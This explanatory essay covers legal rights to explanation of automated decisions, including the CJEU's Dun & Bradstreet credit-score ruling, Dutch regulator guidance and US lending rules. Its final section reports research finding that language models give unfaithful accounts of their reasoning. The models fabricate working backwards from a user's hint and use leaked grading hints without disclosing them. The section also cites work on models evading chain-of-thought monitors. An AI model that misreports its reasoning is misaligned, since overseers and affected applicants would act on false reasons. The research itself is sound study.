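# Explanation and Contestability Rights When AI Reasoning Exceeds Human Comprehension

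## The rights, and why AI that people cannot follow puts them in doubt

A right to explanation legally entitles a person to learn how and why an organisation reached a decision about them. Legislators have written it mainly for automated decisions, in which software refuses a loan or rejects a job application and nobody with the power to change the result has really looked at the case. It usually comes with rights to human review and to contest the outcome. Together, these rights are meant to provide contestability, which is a practical chance to challenge a decision and get it changed if the challenge is sound.

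These rights depend on somebody being able to state the reasons for a decision. A bank's staff can do that when the decision comes from a hand-written scoring rule. But a large neural network is a program that learns its own internal settings from data, and staff may be able to see every setting and still be unable to say why it turned down one applicant and accepted the next. Some systems also outperform the people who would have to check them, so even a clear statement of reasons might not help a reviewer decide whether the reasons were good.

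### What European law gives a person

The version that lawyers discuss most is in the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which took effect in 2018. It protects people of any nationality or place of residence, but not companies. The duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The regulation also covers controllers outside the EU if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. A separate directive covers police and prosecutors working on crime.

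Under Article 22, a person has the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated ..." if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Recital 71, part of the explanatory text that precedes the articles, gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting with no human intervention. Regulators read "solely" as meaning without meaningful human involvement, so the rule still applies if a clerk approves every score without reviewing it.

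The exceptions are wide. A controller may automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the controller must still at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view, and contest the decision. A law that authorises the automation must include its own safeguards.

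Articles 13 to 15 deal with information. Article 13 applies when a controller collects data directly from the person, Article 14 when it obtains the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when the person requests information. All three contain the same clause, which requires the controller to disclose any automated decision-making of the Article 22 kind and give "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences for the person. Article 12 adds that the information must be intelligible and in plain language. The controller must normally reply to a request within a month, free of charge.

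Article 14 excuses a controller from giving the information when doing so "proves impossible" or would take disproportionate effort, an exception that the drafters aimed chiefly at archives and research. Article 15 has no matching exception, so its wording does not support a controller that answers a request by saying its model is too complicated to explain.

The word "explanation" appears in recital 71 but in none of these four articles. The recital's list of suitable safeguards includes a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". The placement of this right started a long argument, because in EU legislation the articles set out the obligations and the recitals guide their interpretation.

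The text of Article 22 may still change. The European Commission proposed rewriting it in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments from November 2025. An early compromise draft in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, appears to have dropped the rewrite, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. White (2026) reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council had agreed its position in October and that the European Parliament had yet to settle its own. Meanwhile, the 2016 wording applies, and the EU's AI Act has added a separate right to an explanation for certain high-risk systems.

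### Did the right exist at all?

Goodman and Flaxman (2016) made the first widely noticed claim about a right to explanation. In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, they predicted that the GDPR would "effectively create" a right for users to ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision about them. They expected large challenges for industry, but also saw an opportunity for computer scientists to design algorithms that avoid discrimination and allow explanation.

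Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, also at Oxford, replied that the regulation contains no right to explanation. They argued that the recital is not binding and that the binding articles give only a limited "right to be informed". On their reading, this right covers how a system works in general, not why it made a particular decision. A lender could satisfy it by saying that its score draws on income, payment history and length of residence, without telling an applicant that he failed because of a missed payment in March. *GDPR Anti-Patterns* (2019), a paper on how large cloud systems conflict with the regulation, reports that, in this camp's view, the person must also first demonstrate significant consequences.

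Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed, basing their argument on the word "meaningful". Information is meaningful to someone, for some use. If the recipient is a layperson with a right to contest the decision, the information must be good enough to contest it with, and a duty to provide such information is a right to explanation, whatever one calls it. This seems the better reading of the articles taken together, since a right to contest a decision is worth little to someone who doesn't know the grounds for it. Wachter and Mittelstadt kept their position in a further paper, written with Chris Russell. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) again listed the absence of a binding right as the first of four barriers to opening up the "black box". Another is the technical difficulty of explaining how a complex system works and why it decided a specific case as it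 did.

The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the legal question in favour of a right to an explanation in *Case C‑203/22* (2025). That ruling does not answer an objection that Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale raised in 2017. They argued that such a right is "probably not the remedy you are looking for", because an explanation can be accurate and still be useless to the person who receives it. Someone refused credit could receive a correct list of four hundred weighted variables and still have no idea whether to appeal. In the subtitle of their 2018 follow-up, *Enslaving the Algorithm*, Edwards and Veale ask about a move to a "right to better decisions".

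### Four obstacles, with different cures

In 2016, the sociologist Jenna Burrell drew what are now the standard distinctions between three reasons people cannot follow automated decisions. A company or a state may keep the procedure secret. The procedure may be open to inspection, but the person may lack the training to read it. Or the mathematics of a learned model may not match the scale and style of human reasoning, so that even experts with full access cannot follow it. A court can order disclosure to deal with secrecy, and an adviser can make up for missing technical skill, but neither does much about the third problem.

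Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, similarly distinguishes organisations that hide their procedures from systems that even their designers cannot understand. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, explains more exactly where understanding fails. Engineers can see every operation that a deep neural network performs, but there are too many to survey, and no single one corresponds to a concept that a person would recognise. So the engineers know in general terms what the system does but cannot say why it gave one output rather than another. They therefore find its mistakes by testing and seldom foresee them. Buijsman's example is Tesla's driving software, which misidentified the full moon as an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway.

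A model is opaque if no person can follow its path from input to output, even with full access to it. A further obstacle, which does not depend on opacity, is that a system's judgement may be better than that of any available reviewer. If the reviewer disagrees with the system, overruling it will usually make the decision worse, and deferring to it makes the review a formality. Making the model's reasoning visible would not by itself help, because the reviewer still could not judge whether the answer is right.

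Buijsman collects experiments that already show milder versions of this. Schemmer and colleagues asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were deceptive, then showed them the answer of an AI system that was right 86% of the time and let them reconsider. People working without the system scored 55.5%, while people working with it scored 53.9%, because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. They would have done far better by copying the system. Dell'Acqua found the opposite failure, relying too much on the system, among 181 professional recruiters who evaluated 44 job candidates. Recruiters who had a system with 85% accuracy spent less time, clicked less and did worse than those who had one with 75%. The hotel study used a modest task with small stakes, so its result may not generalize. Still, human review requires people to follow the system when it is right and correct it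 when it is wrong, and participants in neither study did this reliably.

### What an explanation is for

Whether these obstacles defeat the right depends on what the person the decision is about wants an explanation for. The main purposes are to find factual errors, to contest the grounds for the decision, to learn how to get a different result, and to be treated as someone who is owed reasons.

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell name three aims of explanation for the person affected by a decision: to understand why the decision was made, to have grounds for contesting it, and to see what to change to get the desired result in future. They add that none of these aims requires explaining the system's internal logic.

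Finding factual errors is the most concrete use of understanding a decision. A credit file may contain another person's bankruptcy. Article 16 of the GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, but they can use it only after learning which data counted. Finding these errors requires very little from the model, since a list of the inputs may be enough.

Contesting the grounds of a decision requires knowing more about it. The person accepts the facts but argues that they should not have led to this result. Taylor gives the example of a mortgage applicant who is refused and learns that a short loan history made the difference. That explanation is true, but it leaves out why loan history matters. A long history may be a sign of responsible borrowing, or it may matter only because it goes with being well off, which is a less fair basis for lending and tends to entrench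 inequality. An applicant who knows the factor but not the reason behind it cannot tell which complaint to make.

An explanation that helps someone get a different result can be less complete. A rejected loan applicant can use the fact that two more years of repayments would have changed the decision, but not the fact that the lender tries to avoid risk. Taylor connects this to autonomy and observes that the knowledge has value even when the person cannot change the decision. For example, someone rejected by a health insurer because of an existing illness can look for another insurer or vote for a different healthcare system.

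The last purpose is harder to define, and writers disagree about whether it counts. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh grounds the right to explanation in self-advocacy, a person's ability to speak up for their own interests before the institutions that decide about them. Taylor points out that people ask for reasons when they want to understand one another and hold one another accountable. On such views, a refusal without reasons wrongs the applicant even if the refusal was correct and no appeal would succeed. Explanations take time and effort, however, and Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues argue in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) that society demands one only when the decision affects someone other than the decision-maker, there is reason to suspect an error, and knowing about the error would be of some use. They see no justification for that effort if nobody can act on the explanation.

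These purposes also differ in how much they require an accurate account of how the machine produced its output. A faithful explanation gives that account, while a justification gives reasons that would support the decision, whether or not they produced it. Someone looking for a wrong entry in a file needs a faithful explanation, because a fluent justification could satisfy them while leaving the error uncorrected.

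### The doubt, and the first reply to it

François Biltgen, a judge at the EU's Court of Justice, warned in a speech on the court's case law that the complexity and opacity of advanced systems bring an increasing degree of "blind trust", both from the people who use them and from the people whom the decisions concern (Biltgen, 2024).

Taylor turns the worry into an argument against the right. On this argument, a right to explanation exists only if the case for explanations outweighs the burden of providing them, and for complex models it is uncertain whether anyone can reliably identify the factors that made the difference. An explanation that only an idealised reader could follow does not help actual people. Where the person wants reasons in the full sense, the demand may not even be coherent, and Taylor compares it to asking a cloud to explain why it rained. Taylor concludes that a right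 to explanation may be "literally impossible" in many cases and that society should evaluate the outcomes of automated decisions instead, but concedes that it is unclear how well outcomes can serve the original purposes. Evaluating outcomes can fail an individual, since a lender can have excellent statistics overall even when one applicant's file wrongly records a bankruptcy.

Writers on AI safety make the doubt more general. Roman Yampolskiy's *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that advanced systems will be unable to explain some of their decisions accurately, and that people will be unable to understand some of the explanations that are accurate. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight* (Bowman et al., 2022) studies how to supervise systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. The paper is about training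 and controlling AI rather than decisions about people such as loan applicants, but someone reviewing such a decision under Article 22 would be in the same position as those supervisors.

The first reply is that no human decision-maker has ever met this standard. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that people are "notoriously inaccurate" when they explain their decisions afterward, and the law has never required a record of a loan officer's brain activity. From a survey of American law, they conclude that an explanation has to answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently or two different cases alike. One can often answer these questions by changing an input and observing the output, without following the steps in between. They judged such explanations technically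 feasible in general, though sometimes onerous.

Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024), a blog post, defends the same idea with the example of a stalled car. "The engine died because I forgot to press the clutch" is a true explanation, even though it leaves out nearly all the physics. Engineers likewise use Newtonian mechanics, which later physics has superseded, to explain why a bridge would collapse. On this view, a simplified account of an AI decision goes wrong only when it omits a detail that would change what the person should do. The post admits that current methods sometimes make this mistake, and that it is reasonable to worry about knowing when they have.

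The reply answers the objection that explaining a decision means retracing it. It also works well for people who want to correct a factual error or learn how to get a different result, since they mostly need a reliable account of which inputs mattered. It is less useful to someone contesting the grounds for a decision, who also needs to know why a factor mattered, and it does not resolve the problem of the superior system. A radiologist may learn that a model relied on a faint texture at the edge of a scan and still be unable to judge whether the texture was a good reason. Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommended holding AI to the human standard "for the present", but allowed that a different standard might be right later.

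## A refused phone contract and the EU court's ruling on credit scores

A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to an Austrian woman, identified in court papers as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. She tried to find out why, and her case led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, Case C‑203/22), which confirmed the right to an explanation.

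CK first went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told her. It had given her only a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that this did not let her understand how the agency had arrived at its prediction. The decision became final, but the agency disclosed nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, declared that the agency had fulfilled its duty. CK then sued in Vienna's Administrative Court.

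That court noticed that the information CK had received implied very good credit standing, while the profile behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay even €10 a month. This contradiction was a worse problem than the information's brevity, because it meant that the agency's account was either false or described some other calculation.

Even if the statement about equal weighting were true, she would have learned little from it. Suppose a score is the average of three values, for age, address and sex. Equal weighting means each value counts for a third. She would still not know that her age earned 90 points out of 100 and her address only 5, and she would need to know this to object.

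The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the agency still owed her. The expert's minimum list was:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula that produced the score
- the value CK received on each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value, as when everyone in an age band gets the same points

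With these, CK could recalculate her own score, but she still could not tell whether the agency had used that formula or had written one afterwards to fit her result. To let her verify the information, the expert also wanted the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. The list was to include at least 25 comparable cases, without anonymisation, according to Advocate General Richard de la Tour's advisory opinion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2024), written before the Court ruled.

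### How a score became a decision

The phone operator refused CK a contract, while the agency only supplied the operator with an assessment. Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions, so on a literal reading, the right to an explanation might not have helped CK with either company. The agency could say that it had decided nothing, and the operator could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

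The Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023, when it ruled on a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It had put CK's case on hold until that ruling. As Richard de la Tour summarises it, an agency that automatically calculates how likely someone is to meet payment commitments is itself making an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the result when it establishes, carries out or ends a contract. The duty to explain therefore applies to the company that has the formula.

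The test leaves room for dispute. An operator that rejects everyone below a cut-off clearly draws strongly on the score, but a lender that also looks at payslips and talks to the applicant might deny doing so. Applicants rarely know which process the company used.

### What the Court required

The Vienna court asked what makes information "meaningful" under Article 15. The Court of Justice first compared translations of the regulation. The Dutch and Portuguese versions use words for "useful", the Romanian version uses a word for "relevant", and the English and German words can mean either intelligible or valuable. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information must be both useful and understandable.

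The Court's main argument, in paragraphs 55 to 58, is that the information should enable people to contest a decision under Article 22, which they cannot properly do without understanding the reasons for it. From this the Court derived "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. Selbst and Powles had argued much the same in 2017. The explanation must cover the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data.

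In paragraph 59, the Court held that a controller cannot comply by simply sending a complex formula or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. This almost directly contradicts the Vienna expert, who believed that CK could understand her profile only if she had the formula and the values that went into it. In paragraph 61, the Court added that a controller must let the person understand which of their data it used, and that complex operations do not relieve the controller of its duty to explain.

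Paragraph 62 suggests that an agency might sufficiently explain a credit profile by telling the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. In CK's case, it might be more useful for contesting the decision than for changing her circumstances to get a better one. If she learned that the operator would have accepted her at another address or another age, she could hardly act on that information, but she would have a good argument that such facts should not determine whether she is judged able to pay €10 a month.

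A different part of Article 15, the general right to see one's own data, lets people check for factual errors. The Court pointed out that this right includes data the controller has generated itself, so CK could demand the profile the operator had relied on. The agency also had to explain why this profile differed from the result it had reported to her.

The Court's adviser, Richard de la Tour, wanted the information to be complete enough for the person to check that there was an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result. The Court left this test out of its answer. That is a loss, because the explanation CK first received was easy to understand but apparently untrue. She could tell something was wrong because it contradicted the refusal. If the agency had sent her an equally false account that fit the refusal, she would have had no reason to doubt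 it.

### Trade secrets

A data protection authority or a court may be able to check the information when the applicant cannot. Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, where it would compromise a trade secret, and Austria's Supreme Court regards scoring algorithms as trade secrets. The Court of Justice held in paragraphs 74 to 76 that a member state cannot rule out access in advance like this. A controller that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give it to the authority or court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the applicant may see.

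Richard de la Tour expected few real conflicts, since in his view applicants have no right to the algorithm. Where a conflict does arise, the authority or court receives the full calculation and can compare it with the short account the applicant got. The Vienna court had already recognized that if only officials see the details, CK cannot verify or dispute them herself and depends on how carefully the officials look. In her case, Vienna's enforcement office had accepted the agency's first answer as sufficient.

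The procedure is also slow. The EU court ruled more than five years after the Austrian decision in her favour, and it left the Vienna court to decide what the agency had to disclose.

### The ruling applied to an opaque model

Nothing in the judgment suggests that CK's score came from an opaque model. The expert's formula, values and intervals belong to a traditional scorecard, which an agency can describe briefly and truthfully. It could say, for example, that an applicant lost twelve points for their address and missed the threshold by eight. A neural network with several hundred inputs is much harder to describe this way, because the effect of an address depends on most of the other inputs. The complete account of such a model is the model itself, which does not count as an explanation under paragraph 59. A shorter account can be readable, but it may not describe the principles actually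 applied.

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, describes how a short account of a model's decision can mislead. One common method explains an opaque model by building a simpler one that imitates it, but the imitation does not always behave like the original. A correct summary of the model's general behaviour can mislead too. For example, income might carry half the weight across all applicants, even though credit history decided this particular refusal. Górski adds that people without a technical background often do not know what to make of these outputs.

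The counterfactual answer from paragraph 62 avoids part of the difficulty. The agency changes one entry in CK's file, runs the model again and reports the new result. The report is short, and it is true however complex the model is, because it only describes what the model does. An authority whose staff understood the network no better than CK does could still check the report by changing the address in her file and rerunning the model, provided the agency had kept the version it used.

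However, such a report does not provide a general principle. If CK learned that another postcode would have reversed the refusal, CK still would not know whether the same change would help the next applicant or why postcodes matter.

Whether a controller can meet both demands depends on how strictly "principles" is read. On a loose reading, people need to know which of their data the controller used and how it used them. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), uses nearly the same wording. A lender with an opaque model can provide this information if it tests how small changes to each applicant's data affect the result. On a strict reading, the lender must state the rule that led from the data to the result. If no human can state that rule, the lender would have to switch to a simpler model or let people make the decision, since complexity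 is no excuse.

The loose reading seems more likely, because the Court probably would not have offered the counterfactual answer as an example if it had wanted every lender to provide a general rule. But in paragraph 62 the Court says only that a national court could find such an answer "sufficiently transparent and intelligible", not that the answer would be complete. The Court has not yet ruled on a case that requires it to choose between the readings.

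Górski wants lenders to give consumers a justification instead of a technical explanation. The justification would set out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and connect them in an argument that the applicant can follow. He compares the lender to a judge, who may rely on an expert but cannot just write that the expert has decided.

A justification of this kind would help an applicant contest the grounds and would treat her as someone owed reasons. But a lender could write a persuasive justification that had no part in the result. "Equal weighting" also sounded reasonable. The words "actually applied" rule out such a justification, and CK's experience is a good reason to keep them.

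### Credit law in the EU and the United States

For loans, EU law now goes further than the GDPR. Member states must apply the new Consumer Credit Directive from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). When a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, Article 18(8) lets consumers demand human intervention. This includes a clear and comprehensible explanation, a chance to express their point of view, and a review of both the assessment and the lending decision (Mondaq, *Consumer Credit Directive II*). The lender must inform them of this right.

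The word "involve" sets a much lower threshold than the GDPR's "solely", as Górski points out. A loan officer who reads a score and then makes up her own mind still triggers the duty, so the applicant no longer has to show that the lender drew strongly on the score.

The directive also requires lenders to base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. An applicant who discovers that her postcode counted against her can cite that rule, whereas a right to an explanation alone would give her no standard for judging whether the lender was allowed to use it. The directive would probably not help CK, because it covers credit agreements and an ordinary phone subscription is unlikely to be one.

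The directive is less clear about what the explanation must contain. It mentions the "logic" of the processing, its risks, and its significance and effects on the decision. Górski notes that "logic" could mean anything from a bare notice that the lender used AI to a full set of equations. He treats the GDPR's similar wording as a guide, which would make the Court's ruling in CK's case an obvious place to look.

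For decades, the United States has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a rejected applicant is entitled to the specific reasons, whether a person or a machine made the decision. The letter that gives them is called an adverse action notice. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, lenders have long had to say more than that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, and the official commentary requires the reasons to be factors the lender actually considered. The duty is less demanding than the European one in another respect, because the lender may write "length of residence" without saying how or why it counted.

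The regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), said in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use algorithms they do not fully understand. This matched paragraph 61 of the Court's ruling. A second circular, from 2023, warned lenders not to tick the nearest reason on a sample form if it was not the real one.

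The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 documents that the bureau decided not to enforce while it reviewed them, and it said the withdrawal was not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025).

The duty remains because Congress wrote it into the Act, which has no exception for complicated methods. A lender that pleads complexity still has a weak case, but an applicant can no longer cite the regulator's current guidance against it. The bureau has also cut back Regulation B. In October 2026, two organisations sued the bureau for eliminating or narrowing three of the regulation's protections (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

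Colorado is moving in the other direction. From 1 January 2027, banks there will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or a new account, and give them a way to correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). A bank can do this even with an opaque model, because it can list the inputs without knowing how the model used them.

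## What language models and chess programs can convey of their reasons

The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on whether a lender may use a model that nobody can explain. In April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, proposed an answer in draft guidance on the right to an explanation. It found that no existing technique explains the most opaque models well enough, so an organisation that uses such a model to make decisions about people will probably break the law.

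The AP consulted the public on its 31-page draft guidance from 21 April to 26 May. CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, the notice for a workshop the AP held at a privacy conference in May, gave the release date as "later this year", but no final version seems to have appeared by early December. A final version would show organisations how the regulator that handles Dutch complaints interprets the GDPR, though it would not bind courts.

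### The Dutch scale

The AP ranks models by how easy they are to understand (PPC Land, 2026). The easiest are "insightful" models, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree. The AP's example is a formula that predicts house prices in Groningen as €100,000 plus €5,000 per square metre. Anyone can work out that a 60-square-metre flat should cost €400,000. The formula is easy to follow because each extra metre adds the same amount, more space never lowers the price, and no other factor interferes.

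Large rule sets, regressions with many variables, big decision trees and some neural networks fall in the middle of the scale. An organisation can make these partly transparent with techniques that estimate how much each factor contributed, or with counterfactual explanations. The AP cites an interdisciplinary study which found that no available technique explains a decision completely enough for the person to check it, and warns organisations that they may have to add information.

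The hardest models to explain are opaque ones, in which a higher income might help one applicant and count against another. The AP knows of no technique that sufficiently explains automated decisions by these models, so an organisation has to establish before deploying one whether it can meet its duty to explain at all. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026) gives large neural networks as the example and concludes that organisations using them are unlikely to comply.

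This is stricter than the looser reading of the Court's ruling in CK's case. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), the AP reads "logic" broadly, as mainly the relationship between a person's data and the decision. It also says that someone who asks about their own case should receive the essential elements of the algorithm, such as the weight of each factor in that decision and the intermediate scores or categories. A counterfactual answer would leave these out. In a neural network the intermediate steps are thousands of numbers, and the applicant would learn nothing from a list of them.

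The AP's drafting advice cites an Amsterdam court that found words such as "may", "could" and "possibly" too unclear for an explanation. That standard is sensible for a scorecard, where the lender knows how many points an applicant lost for their address. With an opaque model, however, a careful engineer may only be able to say that the address probably mattered, and a lender that has to avoid "probably" will be tempted to claim more than it knows.

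### Asking a language model why

An employer that uses a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to reject job applications can ask it for its reasons and get a clear paragraph in whatever language the applicant reads. The AP's draft says that this does not count as an explanation, because a language model cannot evaluate its own parameters or training. If a model answers that the square root of 9 is 3 and is then asked to explain, it writes that 3 times 3 is 9, which justifies the answer but does not faithfully explain how the model reached it.

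Since 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic have been able to compare some of these accounts with what happens inside a model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. It uses circuit tracing, which replaces parts of the network with more readable components. Each component tends to respond to something a person can recognise, such as a number ending in 9. The researchers mapped which components influenced which others as the model reached its answer, then suppressed or strengthened some of them in the original model to test whether the output changed as the map predicted.

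The model worked along two paths at once. One estimated the sum's approximate size. The other found the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, and it presumably appeared many times in the model's training text.

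A wrong explanation of a correct sum harms nobody, but a rejected job applicant may act on a wrong explanation of the decision. Suppose a hiring model marks her down for a gap in her employment but, when asked, cites her lack of management experience. She could spend a year gaining that experience and be rejected again because of the gap.

Another example in the same work is closer to what an affected person should worry about. The researchers gave the model a calculation it could not do unaided, involving the cosine of a large number, and said they had got 4 by hand. The model wrote out steps that ended in 4. Circuit tracing showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value that would give 4 when multiplied by 5. A recruiter who adds "I wasn't convinced by her" to an applicant's file might influence a model's assessment in the same way, and the model's written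 reasons could still be entirely about her qualifications.

Circuit tracing cannot yet replace the model's own account. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the method captured only part of the computation. An expert needed hours to follow the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. A loan file is longer, and a bank may refuse thousands of applicants a month.

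The AP's reason for rejecting self-explanation may be slightly too sweeping. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model while it was running and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. So a model's reports about itself can have some connection to its internal state, but at that rate they are too unreliable to be used to tell somebody why they lost a job.

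### How often written reasoning leaves out what mattered

Many current models write out their working, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can influence the answer, so it is a better candidate for a faithful explanation than an account given afterwards.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's chain of thought mentions what influenced its answer. They asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint pointing to a particular option. If the model switched to that option, the hint had probably caused the switch, and the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. They corrected for switches that would have happened by chance.

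The hints took six forms. In one, the user suggested an answer. In another, the prompt showed the model an answer it had supposedly given before. A third put a black square next to the correct option in a series of examples and next to the hinted option in the real question. The other three placed the answer in the question's metadata, in what looked like leaked grading code, or in a message stating that the model had gained unauthorised access to it.

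Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned 25% of the hints it used and DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 39%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process*. The rates fell to 20% and 29% for potentially harmful prompts and were also lower for harder questions. When Chen and colleagues trained a model further on tasks that reward correct answers, its chains of thought became more faithful at first, but the improvement levelled off while most of them still omitted the hint.

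Those models are now old, and Anthropic later reported that its newer ones hardly used such hints, so the test no longer worked. But *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* (2026) found that all thirty models it tested still followed hints. People designed the experiments, and an automated research system developed at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost stopped deferring to the user's opinion, but when the black square marked a wrong option, it switched to that option on 24% of the questions that counted. The apparently leaked grading code had a far larger effect.

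Newer models were not consistently more faithful. OpenAI's GPT-5 mentioned the hints it followed fairly often, while the later GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints at some of the highest rates in the study and rarely mentioned them. The models that most often followed wrong hints without mentioning them were ones that anyone can download and run.

The study also found that models mentioned a hint less often when it pointed to the right answer than when it pointed to a wrong one, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of the gap arose because a model shown a correct hint sometimes solves the problem on its second try without using the hint, and so has no use of it to report. After the researchers removed the questions that a model could sometimes solve unaided, the gap shrank to 19 points but remained in all thirty models. If the same holds for decisions about people, written reasoning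 is least likely to reveal an improper influence when the decision looks sensible, which is also when a reviewer has the least reason to look further.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern. The 2026 study could not reproduce the earlier results for DeepSeek-R1, which followed wrong hints much less often than Chen and colleagues had reported. The scores also depend heavily on which model judges whether each chain of thought is faithful. Claude 3 Opus gave R1 a score close to the one published in 2025, while the newer Claude Opus 4.8 rated the same texts as much more faithful. The tests also used exam questions, which are very different from lending or hiring decisions.

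Chains of thought may deserve more confidence when the task is hard. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that the text becomes much more informative when a model cannot complete a task without writing out the steps, because it then depends on them. This helps safety researchers who want to catch a model planning something complicated, but it is less useful to a rejected job applicant. A model can probably judge a two-page CV without any written steps, so the steps it does write may not have influenced its verdict.

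An employer may not even have the full chain of thought. The developers of most of the newest models release only a summary, so the employer would be passing on a summary of an already incomplete account.

All this supports the AP's rule, although written reasoning can still help with one purpose of explanation, which is finding errors. If the reasoning mentions a bankruptcy that the applicant never had, she has found an error worth correcting, whether or not it caused the refusal. But if the reasoning contains no mistakes, she has learned very little about whether her file contains any.

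### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

An accurate report of a model's reasons would still be of little use if nobody could understand them. Chess is a good place to test whether people can understand the reasons of a system that outperforms them, because programs have been stronger than every human player for decades and strong players have spent their lives learning to understand positions.

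DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to find ideas in AlphaZero that human players did not have, and then to teach those ideas to people. AlphaZero looks ahead through many possible continuations before it moves. The researchers compared the continuations it preferred with those it rejected, and searched the network for patterns of activity that reliably distinguished the two. Each pattern was a candidate concept. The researchers had positions in which it was strongly present, but no name or description for it.

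They then filtered out most of the candidates. To find new ideas, they kept only patterns that fitted AlphaZero's games better than those of human experts. To find ideas that could be learned, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions and checked whether it then chose the stronger version's moves more often in other positions involving the same concept.

Four grandmasters worked through the remaining concepts. They first tried to find the best move in a set of positions, then studied AlphaZero's choices and main lines, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often in the final set than in the first, though some improved far more than others.

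So people can learn at least some superhuman judgement. But the experiment had only four participants and no comparison group, and the players may have improved partly because they had learned to expect surprising moves. It also does not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers had discarded whatever another program failed to learn.

The grandmasters learned from examples, without anybody stating a rule. Any description in words came from people who looked at the positions afterwards, and it might be as wrong as the model's account of its arithmetic. This kind of knowledge is of little use to a rejected borrower. Few borrowers have a grandmaster's training or patience, and even one who studied fifty files and developed a sense of whom the lender turns down would have no stated ground to dispute.

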